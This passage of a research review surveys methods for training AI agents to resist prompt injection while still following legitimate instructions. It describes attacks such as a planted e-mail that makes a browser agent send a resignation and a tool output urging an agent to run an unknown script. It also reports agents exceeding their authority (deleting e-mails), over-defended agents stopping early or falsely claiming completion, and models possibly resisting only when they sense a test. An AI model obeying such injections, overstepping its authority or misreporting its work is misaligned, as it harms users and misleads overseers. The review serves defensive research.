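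Each task avoids the first problem by starting with an easy instruction in a high-priority message, such as to include the word "kiwi" in the response or never to reveal a PIN. A model that fails has almost certainly given in to the attack. A short Python program grades the response, which avoids the second problem. A language model wrote the tasks and graders, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks whose graders sorted these samples correctly, then reviewed those tasks by hand. The grader checks only whether the response follows the high-priority instruction, so it works whatever the attacker writes.

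Each task leaves a lower-priority message blank, and an attacker model without safety guardrails fills it in during training. The attacker writes a message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the grade, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then responds several times to the final message, and a policy-gradient update uses the grades of those responses. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks become harder to resist because it tests them against a model that is improving.

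One group of tasks penalises models for needless refusal, the third problem. In these tasks, the attacker rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden. For example, the high-priority message might give the password as "harmony" and say that it is not confidential. A model that refuses to reveal the password fails the task.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, mixing in some ordinary tasks to preserve its abilities. Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of conflicts in which it kept to the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attacks as they went. Against these attackers, that share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, although people made an average of 52 attempts per task on the trained model and 33 on the original. Chat quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping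 from 71% to 66% and a score for how well its style suits users dropping from 0.46 to 0.40.

Without the tasks against needless refusal, the score on tests of needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, so a developer who looked only at robustness would have preferred the worse model.

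The training also carried over to tool outputs. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, but that set is fixed. On CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

In these tasks, the model writes one response and a program checks its text, whereas a coding agent may take dozens of steps. Most of the instructions a coding agent reads do not conflict with the user's request, and IH-Challenge barely covers such instructions. A response that contains "kiwi" and also does something extra for the attacker still gets full reward, so the grader would not discourage an agent from starring a project because of an instruction in a README.

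### Training browser agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes reinforcement learning on simulated web content that contains injections. Claude earns reward when it identifies the malicious instructions and refuses to follow them, even if they look authoritative or urgent. Anthropic reports an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension. That result also depends on other safeguards, including classifiers that scan untrusted content for injections, so the training may be only partly responsible for the low rate.

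Anthropic says a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that the problem is far from solved. Its test attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the rate is a percentage of all attacks the model encountered. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent. The attacker can test candidate attacks in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions before settling on one. In one attack it found, a planted e-mail made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against such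 attacks, prioritising those that currently worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It still considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) extended this work to a much larger training run at OpenAI. They let an attacker model edit one tool output or a few files in ordinary training tasks. The attacker earned reward if the agent carried out a stated goal, such as posting a secret key to a web address. The agent earned reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. This is close to the penalty model above, since the original task is used to check for success and the attacker's goal is used to check for harm.

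OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the finished attacker, GPT-Red. To make the test demanding, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also excluded several data sets and all agentic coding tasks from this robustness training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, though some of the failures may be grading errors. New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition succeeded less than 4% of the time.

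One of their examples resembles the malicious setup steps discussed earlier. The agent received a tool output with a message that the project's check command lacked a required step, along with a replacement that would download and run an unknown script. GPT-5.5 installed the replacement, while GPT-5.6 ran the original checking tool directly and finished the work. At least in this case, GPT-5.6 had evidently learned to reject more than just requests unrelated to the task.

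The attacker could not edit privileged files such as a user's AGENTS.md, so this training gives the agent no practice resisting a malicious context file in a downloaded project.

### Three academic methods and their rewards

Researchers not involved in training the products have published their reward functions in more detail. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARLAS, which trains a web agent and an attacker together. (This is a different group from the one that studied learning from a user's approval.) The agent's prompt includes invented private details, such as a password, and at every step the attacker adds text to the page to try to make the agent reveal them.

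AdvSim2Real, Hashmi and colleagues' system, adds attacks in a second stage, after the injection-free training described earlier. The attacker may name a target action for the agent to take. The table compares the agent's reward in the two systems, assuming the AdvSim2Real attacker has named a target.

| What happens in the run | ARLAS | AdvSim2Real |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the task and resists the attack | +1 | +1 |
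| It fails the task but resists the attack | −1 | 0 |
| It completes the task but also does what the attacker wants | −1 | +1 |
| It fails the task and does what the attacker wants | −1 | −1 |

In ARLAS, a leak ends the run, so the agent cannot make up for it by completing the task. But ARLAS penalises a leak no more than an ordinary failure. An agent that would fail anyway loses no reward by leaking the password, so the penalty is weakest on the tasks the agent is most likely to fail. AdvSim2Real has the opposite weakness because its attack penalty applies only to failed tasks. An agent that uploads a private file and then completes the task earns full reward if the judge accepts the result.

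### What ARLAS and AdvSim2Real achieved

Wang and colleagues first trained the ARLAS agent and attacker to imitate successful runs by larger models, then trained both with GRPO. The agent trained against every earlier version of the attacker as well as the latest one, so that it would not lose old defences. They tested the agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose tasks and attacks were not used in training.

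| Agent based on Gemma 3 12B | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS with only the latest attacker | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Trained only to complete tasks | 8.0% | 21.4% |

ARLAS brought only a small improvement on AgentDojo, and with Qwen3 14B the improvement was even smaller, from 1.6% to 1.4%. The ARLAS agent was clearly safer than the alternatives on unseen tasks from its own web environment, so a lot of what it learned did not carry over to AgentDojo.

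The last row matters more for the main question because it measures attack success before and after training that rewarded only task completion. The rate rose from 6.3% to 8.0%, with almost no variation between three training runs. The argument about task rewards predicts this rise, but the effect is modest. Task success also fell, so the web training may have made the model worse on AgentDojo in general. The imitation stage could also have contributed. On the web tasks, the agent trained only for completion was about as vulnerable as the original model.

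In AdvSim2Real, Hashmi and colleagues reward the attacker only when its injection turns a successful run into a failure, which they call a success flip. They save a run in which the agent completed the task, replay it up to a chosen step, insert the injection and let the agent continue. This avoids rewarding the attacker for failures that would have happened anyway. The agent then trains on a mixture of new attacks, earlier attacks and clean tasks.

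Over both stages, completion under attack rose from 48.07% to 57.48%, and completion without attacks rose from 74.89% to 81.33%. The first stage produced about two-thirds of the gain under attack. When Hashmi and colleagues skipped that stage, the agent still reached 57.04% under attack. Either stage alone can therefore produce most of the gain, which suggests that much of it comes from the agent getting better at web tasks rather than from a specific resistance to attackers.

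Task completion rose from 23.00% to 30.72% against Kimi-K3, a much stronger attacker that was not used in training. Some of the gain comes from finishing in time, since the original agent ran out of actions in 28.3% of these runs, compared with about 15% for the trained agents. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the agent from the end of the first stage against Kimi-K3, so it is unclear how much the attack training contributed. The final agent's completion rate was still about 50 percentage points lower under this attack than without it.

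### Rewarding the agent's reasons

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RETA, which also rewards the agent's stated reasoning. After each tool output, the agent must explain how its next action serves the user's task. A judge model checks whether the agent has pointed out any text that tries to redirect it, and whether the planned action follows from the user's task alone. The reward gives more weight to rejecting the attacker's task and completing the user's than to the reasoning.

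RETA's training algorithm standardises each of these rewards separately before combining them. A developer can therefore put more weight on rejecting attacks without standardisation cancelling the change, whereas standard GRPO limits the effect of a large penalty.

An attacker model produces the attacks in an earlier stage, working against an untrained copy of the agent. The attacker earns extra reward for strategies unlike those it has already used. When He and colleagues tested the trained agents on AgentDojo with six kinds of attack that adapt to the defence, the attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against the other, and no kind of attack reached a 10% success rate.

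A preliminary experiment isolated the effect of written reasoning by comparing supervised training of Qwen3-4B on attack examples with and without it.

| Training | Task success without attacks | Unseen fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Attack examples | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Attack examples with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.19% | 27.5% |

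Reasoning about the user's task made the agent safer and more useful than attack examples alone did, but neither version matched the original model's success on clean tasks. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, so the last two figures in that column represent 16 and 11 successful attacks.

The judge's second criterion could cause problems in coding tasks. Taken literally, it forbids an agent from following a README instruction to run ./setup.sh if the user only asked it to fix a test and didn't mention the script. The agent could satisfy the judge by arguing that fixing a test requires preparing it, but that argument gets harder to make the more a project's procedure differs from what the user would guess.

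### Attack rates for models released in 2026

System cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, show low attack success rates for models released in the summer of 2026. In the card for Claude Fable 5, published in June, adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time when the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, as reported by Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic reports in the same card that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet seen on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use safety tests, however, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

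OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 achieved a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest benchmark of direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. TechRepublic reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) that attacks through tools and external content, which would include READMEs and web pages, succeeded more often.

These figures are not comparable between companies, because the attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts differ. Like other comparisons of finished models, they also cannot isolate the effect of task rewards. They do show that models can go through large-scale agent training and still have low attack success rates, so developers can largely suppress any obedience that task rewards teach, at least for the attacks they test.

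### Learning the style of the training attacks

An agent can avoid the penalty without learning anything about authorisation. If every training attack is an urgent command in capital letters, the agent can earn full reward by ignoring such commands, yet it would still obey an attacker who wrote politely. Even a small penalty appears to work in training, because the agent can tell injected instructions from other text by their style.

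He and colleagues found a similar result in a pilot study. They trained Qwen3-4B on attacks written by another model, most of which followed just two templates. After training, attacks like those in the training set succeeded less often, but the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also tested existing defences. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. This comparison overstates the difference, because the adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, while the fixed attacks ran on 420.

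Training a model on a varied set of attacks still leaves gaps in its defences. After training GPT-5-Mini on IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues froze it and trained a new attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose steadily. Using a second model to check the responses slowed this rise but didn't stop it.

The usual reply is to train against attackers that keep changing. ARLAS did better on AgentDojo when the agent trained against the whole history of attackers, and Wallace and colleagues found that their attacker used a wider range of strategies when it had to defeat many different models. RETA's reward for new strategies also seems to help, though the evidence that it produces a better final agent is weak. Over five rounds, the success rate of an unseen kind of attack fell from 50% to 20% with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it, so the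 two runs started far apart and ended only 5 points from each other.

Developers can also make style useless as a clue by writing some legitimate setup steps in an urgent tone and some injections in the calm prose of a README. An agent that relies on tone will then lose reward on both. The tasks against needless refusal in IH-Challenge partly do this by making permitted requests look forbidden.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested, whatever the attack looks like. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider it alongside evidence that the model can be aware of being evaluated. The caution concerns alignment tests in general, but it applies to injections too. An agent that resisted attacks only when it suspected a test would earn the same reward as one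 that always resisted them.

### Harm that the checker misses

The penalty discourages only harm that the checker can detect, so it has no effect on any kind of action for which *d* is zero. ARLAS detects a leak by searching the agent's tool calls for the private text, so it would miss a password written backwards. The attacker's reward depends on the same search, so the attacker has no reason to discover that trick, and the agent never practises against it.

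Small changes to the agent's work are harder still to detect. A checker that looked only for leaks and deleted files would miss the altered start time in Gong and colleagues' workshop announcement. Judges also make mistakes. Hashmi and colleagues note that their simulated web can show a value the agent never entered, and that the judge may accept a wrong calculation.

The developer planted the attack, so they know what to look for. If the injection tells the agent to announce an 11 a.m. start, a program can search the announcement for that time. This works for attacks with a stated goal, like those in Wallace and colleagues' setup, but not for unforeseen damage the agent does along the way.

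When an agent exploits an undetected flaw in the grader, it earns reward for work it didn't do, so training strengthens the behaviour. But an agent that obeys an injected instruction undetected usually earns no extra reward, so training doesn't change its tendency to obey unless the injection also helps with the task.

Training on easily detected harm may also reduce harm that is harder to detect. A Python program can grade every task in IH-Challenge, but the trained model also improved on conflicts that only a judge model could grade. For instance, its robustness in conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 84% to 95%.

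A developer could try to compensate for a weak checker with a larger penalty, but false alarms limit how large the penalty can be. Suppose following a legitimate instruction raises the expected reward by *D* before any penalty, and the checker wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the runs in which the agent does so. With a penalty of *c*, the net change in expected reward is *D* − *fc*, so training still encourages following the instruction only if *c* is below *D*/*f*. If *D* = 0.3, the limit is 6 when *f* is 5% and 3 when *f* is 10%. In the second case, a penalty of 5.7 would teach even an agent that recognised every injection to stop following the project's own setup steps.

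## Teaching agents which instructions the user has authorised

An agent that loses reward for obeying planted instructions can avoid the penalty by ignoring every instruction it finds in files or on web pages. This overdefence makes it fail at tasks that depend on a legitimate instruction in one of those places.

A benchmark can detect overdefence only if its tasks depend on instructions found in the agent's environment, and few do. In AgentDojo, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds while working. On the other 91, an agent loses little by ignoring every instruction it finds.

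### Defences on tasks that need outside instructions

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 open-ended tasks about shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must act on to finish. For example, a bank holds a large payment until the agent enters a code sent by e-mail. Combining the tasks with 28 attacks gives 560 injection cases. The attacks appear where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a page, and not in the site owner's own text.

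They tested ten defences. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is a model in its own right.

| Defence | How it works | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool output | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool outputs as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% |
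| PromptGuard2 | Filters tool outputs | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters tool outputs | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Filters tool outputs | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem irrelevant at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's tool permissions as it works | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% |
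| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Trains the model to resist injections | 55.0% | 9.0% |

Most of the defences either let through more than a quarter of the attacks or stopped the agent from doing its job. PIGuard and ProtectAI could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. CaMeL writes its program before the agent has read anything, so the program has no step for entering a code that a bank asks for later. PromptGuard2 discards the whole tool output when it detects an attack, and the agent completed only 20.8% of its tasks under attack, although the defence looks harmless on clean tasks.

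Meta-SecAlign-70B had the best balance. But the model it was built from completed only 10% of the tasks, so its score doesn't show how much the defence reduced task completion.

Some newer models did well without any added defence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the clean tasks. The standard attack succeeded against it 0.9% of the time, and attacks that the researchers adapted to each scenario succeeded 3.0% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that developers had trained such models on the standard attack's template, and they consider their own attacks weak against recent models. Still, the result suggests a model can resist at least simple attacks without ignoring the instructions it needs.

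### Agents that stop one step early

Dhouib and colleagues examined how defensive training affects ordinary tasks. In one task, the user asks for a password change and a tool e-mails a verification code. The original model reads the code and changes the password. A defended model stops and asks the user for the code, although it was told to finish the whole task without further help. In another task, a payroll service requires validated timesheets, but a defended model skips the validation and claims to have finished.

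The researchers compared two kinds of defensive training on seven such tasks, using Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The original model completed all seven. A version trained to imitate fixed answers completed none, and one trained with SecAlign++ completed three. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts do not measure how common it is.

SecAlign++ trains on pairs of responses, one to the user's request and one to the injected instruction, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. Dhouib and colleagues attribute the early stopping to one-sided training, which consistently discourages acting on injected directions in tool outputs but gives the model much less reason to act on legitimate ones. IH-Challenge's tasks against needless refusal address a similar imbalance. SecAlign++ also controls only the relative likelihood of the two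 responses, so training can make both less likely and other behaviour, such as stopping, more likely.

### Training a model to behave as if the attack were absent

RAISED, a method proposed by Dhouib and colleagues, first uses a frozen copy of the model to write small simulated tasks, each with three to six tools, a user request and a program that checks for success. Many tasks reveal a necessary step only in a tool output. For instance, an error message may name the correct record, or an action that seems to finish the job may return only a provisional result. For about 30% of the tasks in which a tool reveals the next step, the researchers request wording that resembles an injection, so the model can't rely on tone to recognise an attack.

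The frozen copy then solves the tasks, and the researchers keep 10,000 successful runs. In separate calls, the same copy writes attacks to insert into the tool outputs.

A second copy, the student, trains on these runs. At each token *i* that the frozen copy wrote, let *q*ᵢ be the probabilities it gave to the possible next tokens after reading the clean text. The student reads *h*ᵢ′, which is either the same clean text or a version containing the attacks, with equal probability. Its own probabilities are *p*(· | *h*ᵢ′), and training minimises

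Σᵢ D_KL(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*(· | *h*ᵢ′))

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Minimising it trains the student to continue attacked text as the original model continued the clean version. The legitimate instruction appears in both versions, so the student also learns to keep acting on it.

| Gemma 4 12B | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn benign utility | AgentDyn attack success |
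|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

RAISED and SecAlign++ stop attacks about equally well on Gemma, but RAISED preserves much more of the agent's usefulness, especially on AgentDyn. RAISED had no such advantage on AgentDyn with Qwen3.8-27B, which already resisted most attacks. SecAlign++ completed 70.0% of the clean tasks there and RAISED 68.3%, both slightly more than the original model.

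Much of the difference between the two methods on Gemma comes from the training examples. SecAlign++ normally trains on single questions and answers that involve no tools. When Dhouib and colleagues applied its training objective to their own generated runs, benign utility on AgentDyn was 55.6%, which closed about 10 of the 14.4 points between the methods. They also ran RAISED without asking for tasks that hide a step in a tool output, and utility fell from 60.0% to 56.7%. That drop is two tasks out of 60, so it is only weak evidence that the hidden-step tasks help.

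RAISED is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce another's outputs. The success checks only select which runs to keep, and the student gets no reward for finishing a task. The results therefore show that a model can resist attacks while still using legitimate guidance, but not that rewards would teach it to do so. A developer could reuse the generated tasks for reward training, since each has a success check and each attack has a stated goal.

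The student also inherits the original model's mistakes. If the maintainers ask for stars in their own README, the original model may star the project. That request is part of the clean text, so when the original does this, the student learns to do it too. The student learns to ignore text that an attacker added, which is different from checking what the user authorised.

All of these tests used attacks that were not tailored to the defended model. Dhouib and colleagues also tried a program that optimises attacks against a particular model, but in most cases it never found a successful attack to learn from. They do not count this as evidence of resistance.

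### One instruction in four versions

To teach an agent which instructions the user has authorised, a developer needs tasks in which the same instruction is sometimes authorised and sometimes not. Whether following the instruction helps complete the task must vary independently of authorisation, or the agent could learn to follow any instruction that helps, even if the user hasn't authorised it.

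The README line "Run ./setup.sh before running the tests" is enough to build a set of tasks in which following the same instruction can help or harm the user. In the helpful versions, the script creates the missing test database. In the harmful ones, the database already exists and the script erases the user's old test records. The agent earns reward only if it repairs the test and runs the script when it is helpful but not when it is harmful. The table gives the reward when the repair succeeds.

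| Version | The user's request | What the script does | Reward if the agent runs it | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised, helpful | Run the README's setup script and fix the failing test | Creates the missing database | 1 | 0 |
| Authorised, harmful | The same, adding that the script may erase the old records | Erases the old records | 1 | 0 |
| Unauthorised, helpful | Fix the failing test, but don't create or change any databases | Creates the missing database | 0 | 1 |
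| Unauthorised, harmful | Fix the failing test, but don't create or change any databases | Erases the old records | 0 | 1 |

A program can grade all four by running the test and checking the databases and the command log. The next table shows how much reward an agent would earn by following each of four simple rules. In the table, "helpful" means the script helps repair the test.

| Rule | Authorised, helpful | Authorised, harmful | Unauthorised, helpful | Unauthorised, harmful |
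|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never obey | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obey if helpful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obey if authorised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary coding tasks with an accurate README resemble cases where the instructions are both authorised and helpful. Any rule except never obeying earns full reward on these tasks. Planted attacks add instructions that are unauthorised and harmful. An agent that always obeys then loses reward, but one that obeys whatever helps with the task still earns full reward in both cases. The usual injection training therefore gives the agent little reason to check whether the user has authorised an instruction. RAISED has the same gap because the model that writes its attacks doesn't see the user's request, so the attacks will mostly be irrelevant to that request.

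Some defences apply the "obey if helpful" rule deliberately. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes one called Task Shield, which extracts the instructions from a text and scores each on whether it contributes to the user's goals. It would let the agent run a setup script that creates the missing database, even if the user had asked the agent to leave the databases alone.

Training the agent on just the two helpful versions can be enough to stop the first three rules from earning full reward. The script is identical in both and only the request differs, so always obeying, never obeying and obeying what helps each earn half the reward.

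The other versions rule out more complicated habits. Two yes-or-no facts, whether an instruction is authorised and whether it helps, allow 16 possible rules for when to obey. Each version eliminates half of the remaining rules, so the developer needs all four to leave one. Without the authorised, harmful version, for example, an agent could learn to obey only when an instruction is both authorised and helpful. It would then skip steps the user had explicitly requested whenever it thought them pointless. The harm in that version should be something the user knows about and accepts. Otherwise the developer would be teaching the agent to carry out a dangerous instruction that the user authorised without understanding it.

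If the four versions are equally common and equally easy, an agent that cannot tell them apart earns half the available reward however often it obeys. Training then pushes it in neither direction until it starts to use the request. In practice the unauthorised, helpful version is harder, because the agent has to repair the test without the database. Suppose it succeeds there 30% of the time when it leaves the script alone, and 80% of the time when it acts correctly in the other versions. For an agent that obeys 60% of the time in every version, the average push is

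0.6 × 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.8) / 4 = +0.03

so the set as a whole would encourage obedience. The developer could correct this by choosing faults that the agent can find from the source code alone.

Even a perfect score would not prove that the agent cares about permission, because it might have learned only that graders penalise forbidden changes. But the agent would still have to read the user's request to earn that score, which ordinary task rewards do not require.

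Nobody appears to have trained an agent with outcome rewards on a set like this. The closest result comes from Wang and colleagues. In their written-skills control, praising the agent for leaving unauthorised tasks undone cut obedience from 35.0% to 5.8%.

### Helpful instructions that the user never authorised

The unauthorised, helpful version is easy to grade because the user prohibits changes to the databases. Real users are seldom that specific. Suppose a user asks only for the test to be fixed, and the setup script would upgrade a database server that every project on the computer shares. The upgrade would let the test run but might break another project, and the user has neither authorised nor prohibited it.

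*AIRGuard* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, uses the principle "Data can inform; only authority can authorize." *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) adds that what an agent reads may fill in the details of authority the user has already given, but cannot create new authority. The e-mailed code is a detail of the password change the user requested. Upgrading the shared server is harder to classify, since it could be a detail of fixing the test or a separate decision about the user's computer.

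During training, whoever writes the task and its grader decides which instructions the user has authorised. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' tasks, the agent must open a course for enrolment, and a tool's output includes an instruction to publish the syllabus first. The model trained with SecAlign++ asks the user whether to publish it. Dhouib and colleagues count this as a failure because the user wanted the task finished without further involvement, but a university might prefer the agent to ask before publishing something to students. In AgentDyn, an error message about conflicting changes to a repository tells the agent either to fetch the latest version first or to force an overwrite. Both get past the error, but overwriting could destroy a colleague's work.

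The companies' published rules partly leave it to the model to judge what the user has authorised. Askell and colleagues, for example, want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants.

Developers could permit a list of routine steps whose effects are local and easy to undo, and let users decide whether to authorise anything else. AIRGuard takes a similar approach by counting installing a project's dependencies as legitimate, according to *Standing, Not Truth*. Actions on the shared server would not be on the list, so the agent would have to ask the user.

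Current agents often exceed their authority even when no attacker is involved. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user asked. In their opening example, a user asks which e-mails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, each in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the level of reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

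The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. They exceeded it in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if developers penalised agents for obeying attackers but not for doing unrequested extra work. The benchmark can't confirm that explanation, because it tests only finished models.

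Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of the unauthorised behaviour. A penalty based only on such harm would miss all of it.

### Grading permission that the user only implied

One objection to rewarding agents for doing only what the user authorised is that most permission is implicit. A program can check whether an agent ran a script, but not whether the user would have minded. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks actions that the user's prompt did not authorise, but it does not aim to handle ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

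A developer could avoid the problem by recognising only explicit permission. An earlier version of OpenAI's rules, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, came close to this by telling the model to treat instructions in tool outputs as information unless explicit instructions outside the quoted material said otherwise. Compliance with such a rule is easy to grade, but applied strictly, the rule would require users to approve every setup step in a README, which would bring back overdefence.

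Matched pairs of requests involving the same file, like those of Wang and colleagues, solve part of the problem because the developer knows the correct action in advance, so the grader never has to interpret what the user meant. Permission can be implicit if it is clear. For example, "Get this project running" implies permission to run the setup script, while "Tell me what this README says" does not. For less obvious requests, a developer could ask several people what the user would want, and train on a request only if nearly all of them agreed.

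Pairs also provide a measure of progress. Wang and colleagues define the authorisation gap as the rate at which an agent carries out a task when the user authorises it, minus the rate for the same content when the user does not. A perfect agent has a gap of 100 points, while agents that always obey or never obey have a gap of zero. The median gap fell from 93 to 39 points across the 25 combinations of model, task and learning method in which obedience to unauthorised instructions rose on the training texts.

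An agent could still learn to look for a particular phrase, so the wording of the requests needs to vary. Some pairs should also differ in how the agent acts, not just whether it does. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a case in which the agent is right to make a payment, but an attacker's message changes the account that receives it. A grader that checked only whether the agent had used the payment tool would miss the changed account.

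A second reply is to specify the unauthorised actions before the agent starts. Each task from Zhang and colleagues has a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and a list of actions that exceed the instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the listed actions include posting from the user's account. Programs compare the files before and after the run, and a judge model reviews the record of the agent's actions. The judge model's verdict on unauthorised actions matched a human's in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

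This shows that much of the grading can be automated once a person has drawn the boundary. But the list covers only what its author anticipated, and an agent may overstep in other ways. Grading errors would also matter more in training than in a benchmark, because an agent could learn to exploit the cases that the judge gets wrong.

When permission is unclear, the agent can ask. Zhang and colleagues include a simulated user who replies only when the agent makes contact. This user approves proposals within the original request, refuses unauthorised ones and does not volunteer what the limits are. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. However, the researchers did not assign agents to ask,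 so the runs with questions may differ in other ways.

A training environment could include a simulated user like this and charge a small price for each question. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *r* that the user would approve of an instruction. It earns 1 for acting as the user would want and 0 otherwise, and a question costs *a*. Acting without asking earns *r* on average, leaving the instruction alone earns 1 − *r*, and asking first earns 1 − *a*. Asking is therefore the best choice when

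*a* < min(*r*, 1 − *r*)

If asking the user carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should ask when it thinks the chance of approval is between 10% and 90%, and otherwise decide for itself. A higher penalty makes the agent ask less often, so the developer can set it higher for harmless steps than for risky ones.

Benchmarks for overdefence can discourage agents from checking with the user. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation on AgentDyn, so they instructed them to complete every task without asking. That makes sense for measuring whether an agent can finish, but a developer who chose models by this score alone would favour agents that never ask. Dhouib and colleagues avoid part of the problem by including some training tasks that lack a necessary detail only the user can supply.

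A simulated user is also more patient and consistent than a real one. Zhang and colleagues note that real users may be unavailable, change their minds or be swayed by how the agent describes its proposal. Real users may also tire of confirmation requests and start approving them without reading, so they could approve an attacker's instruction too.
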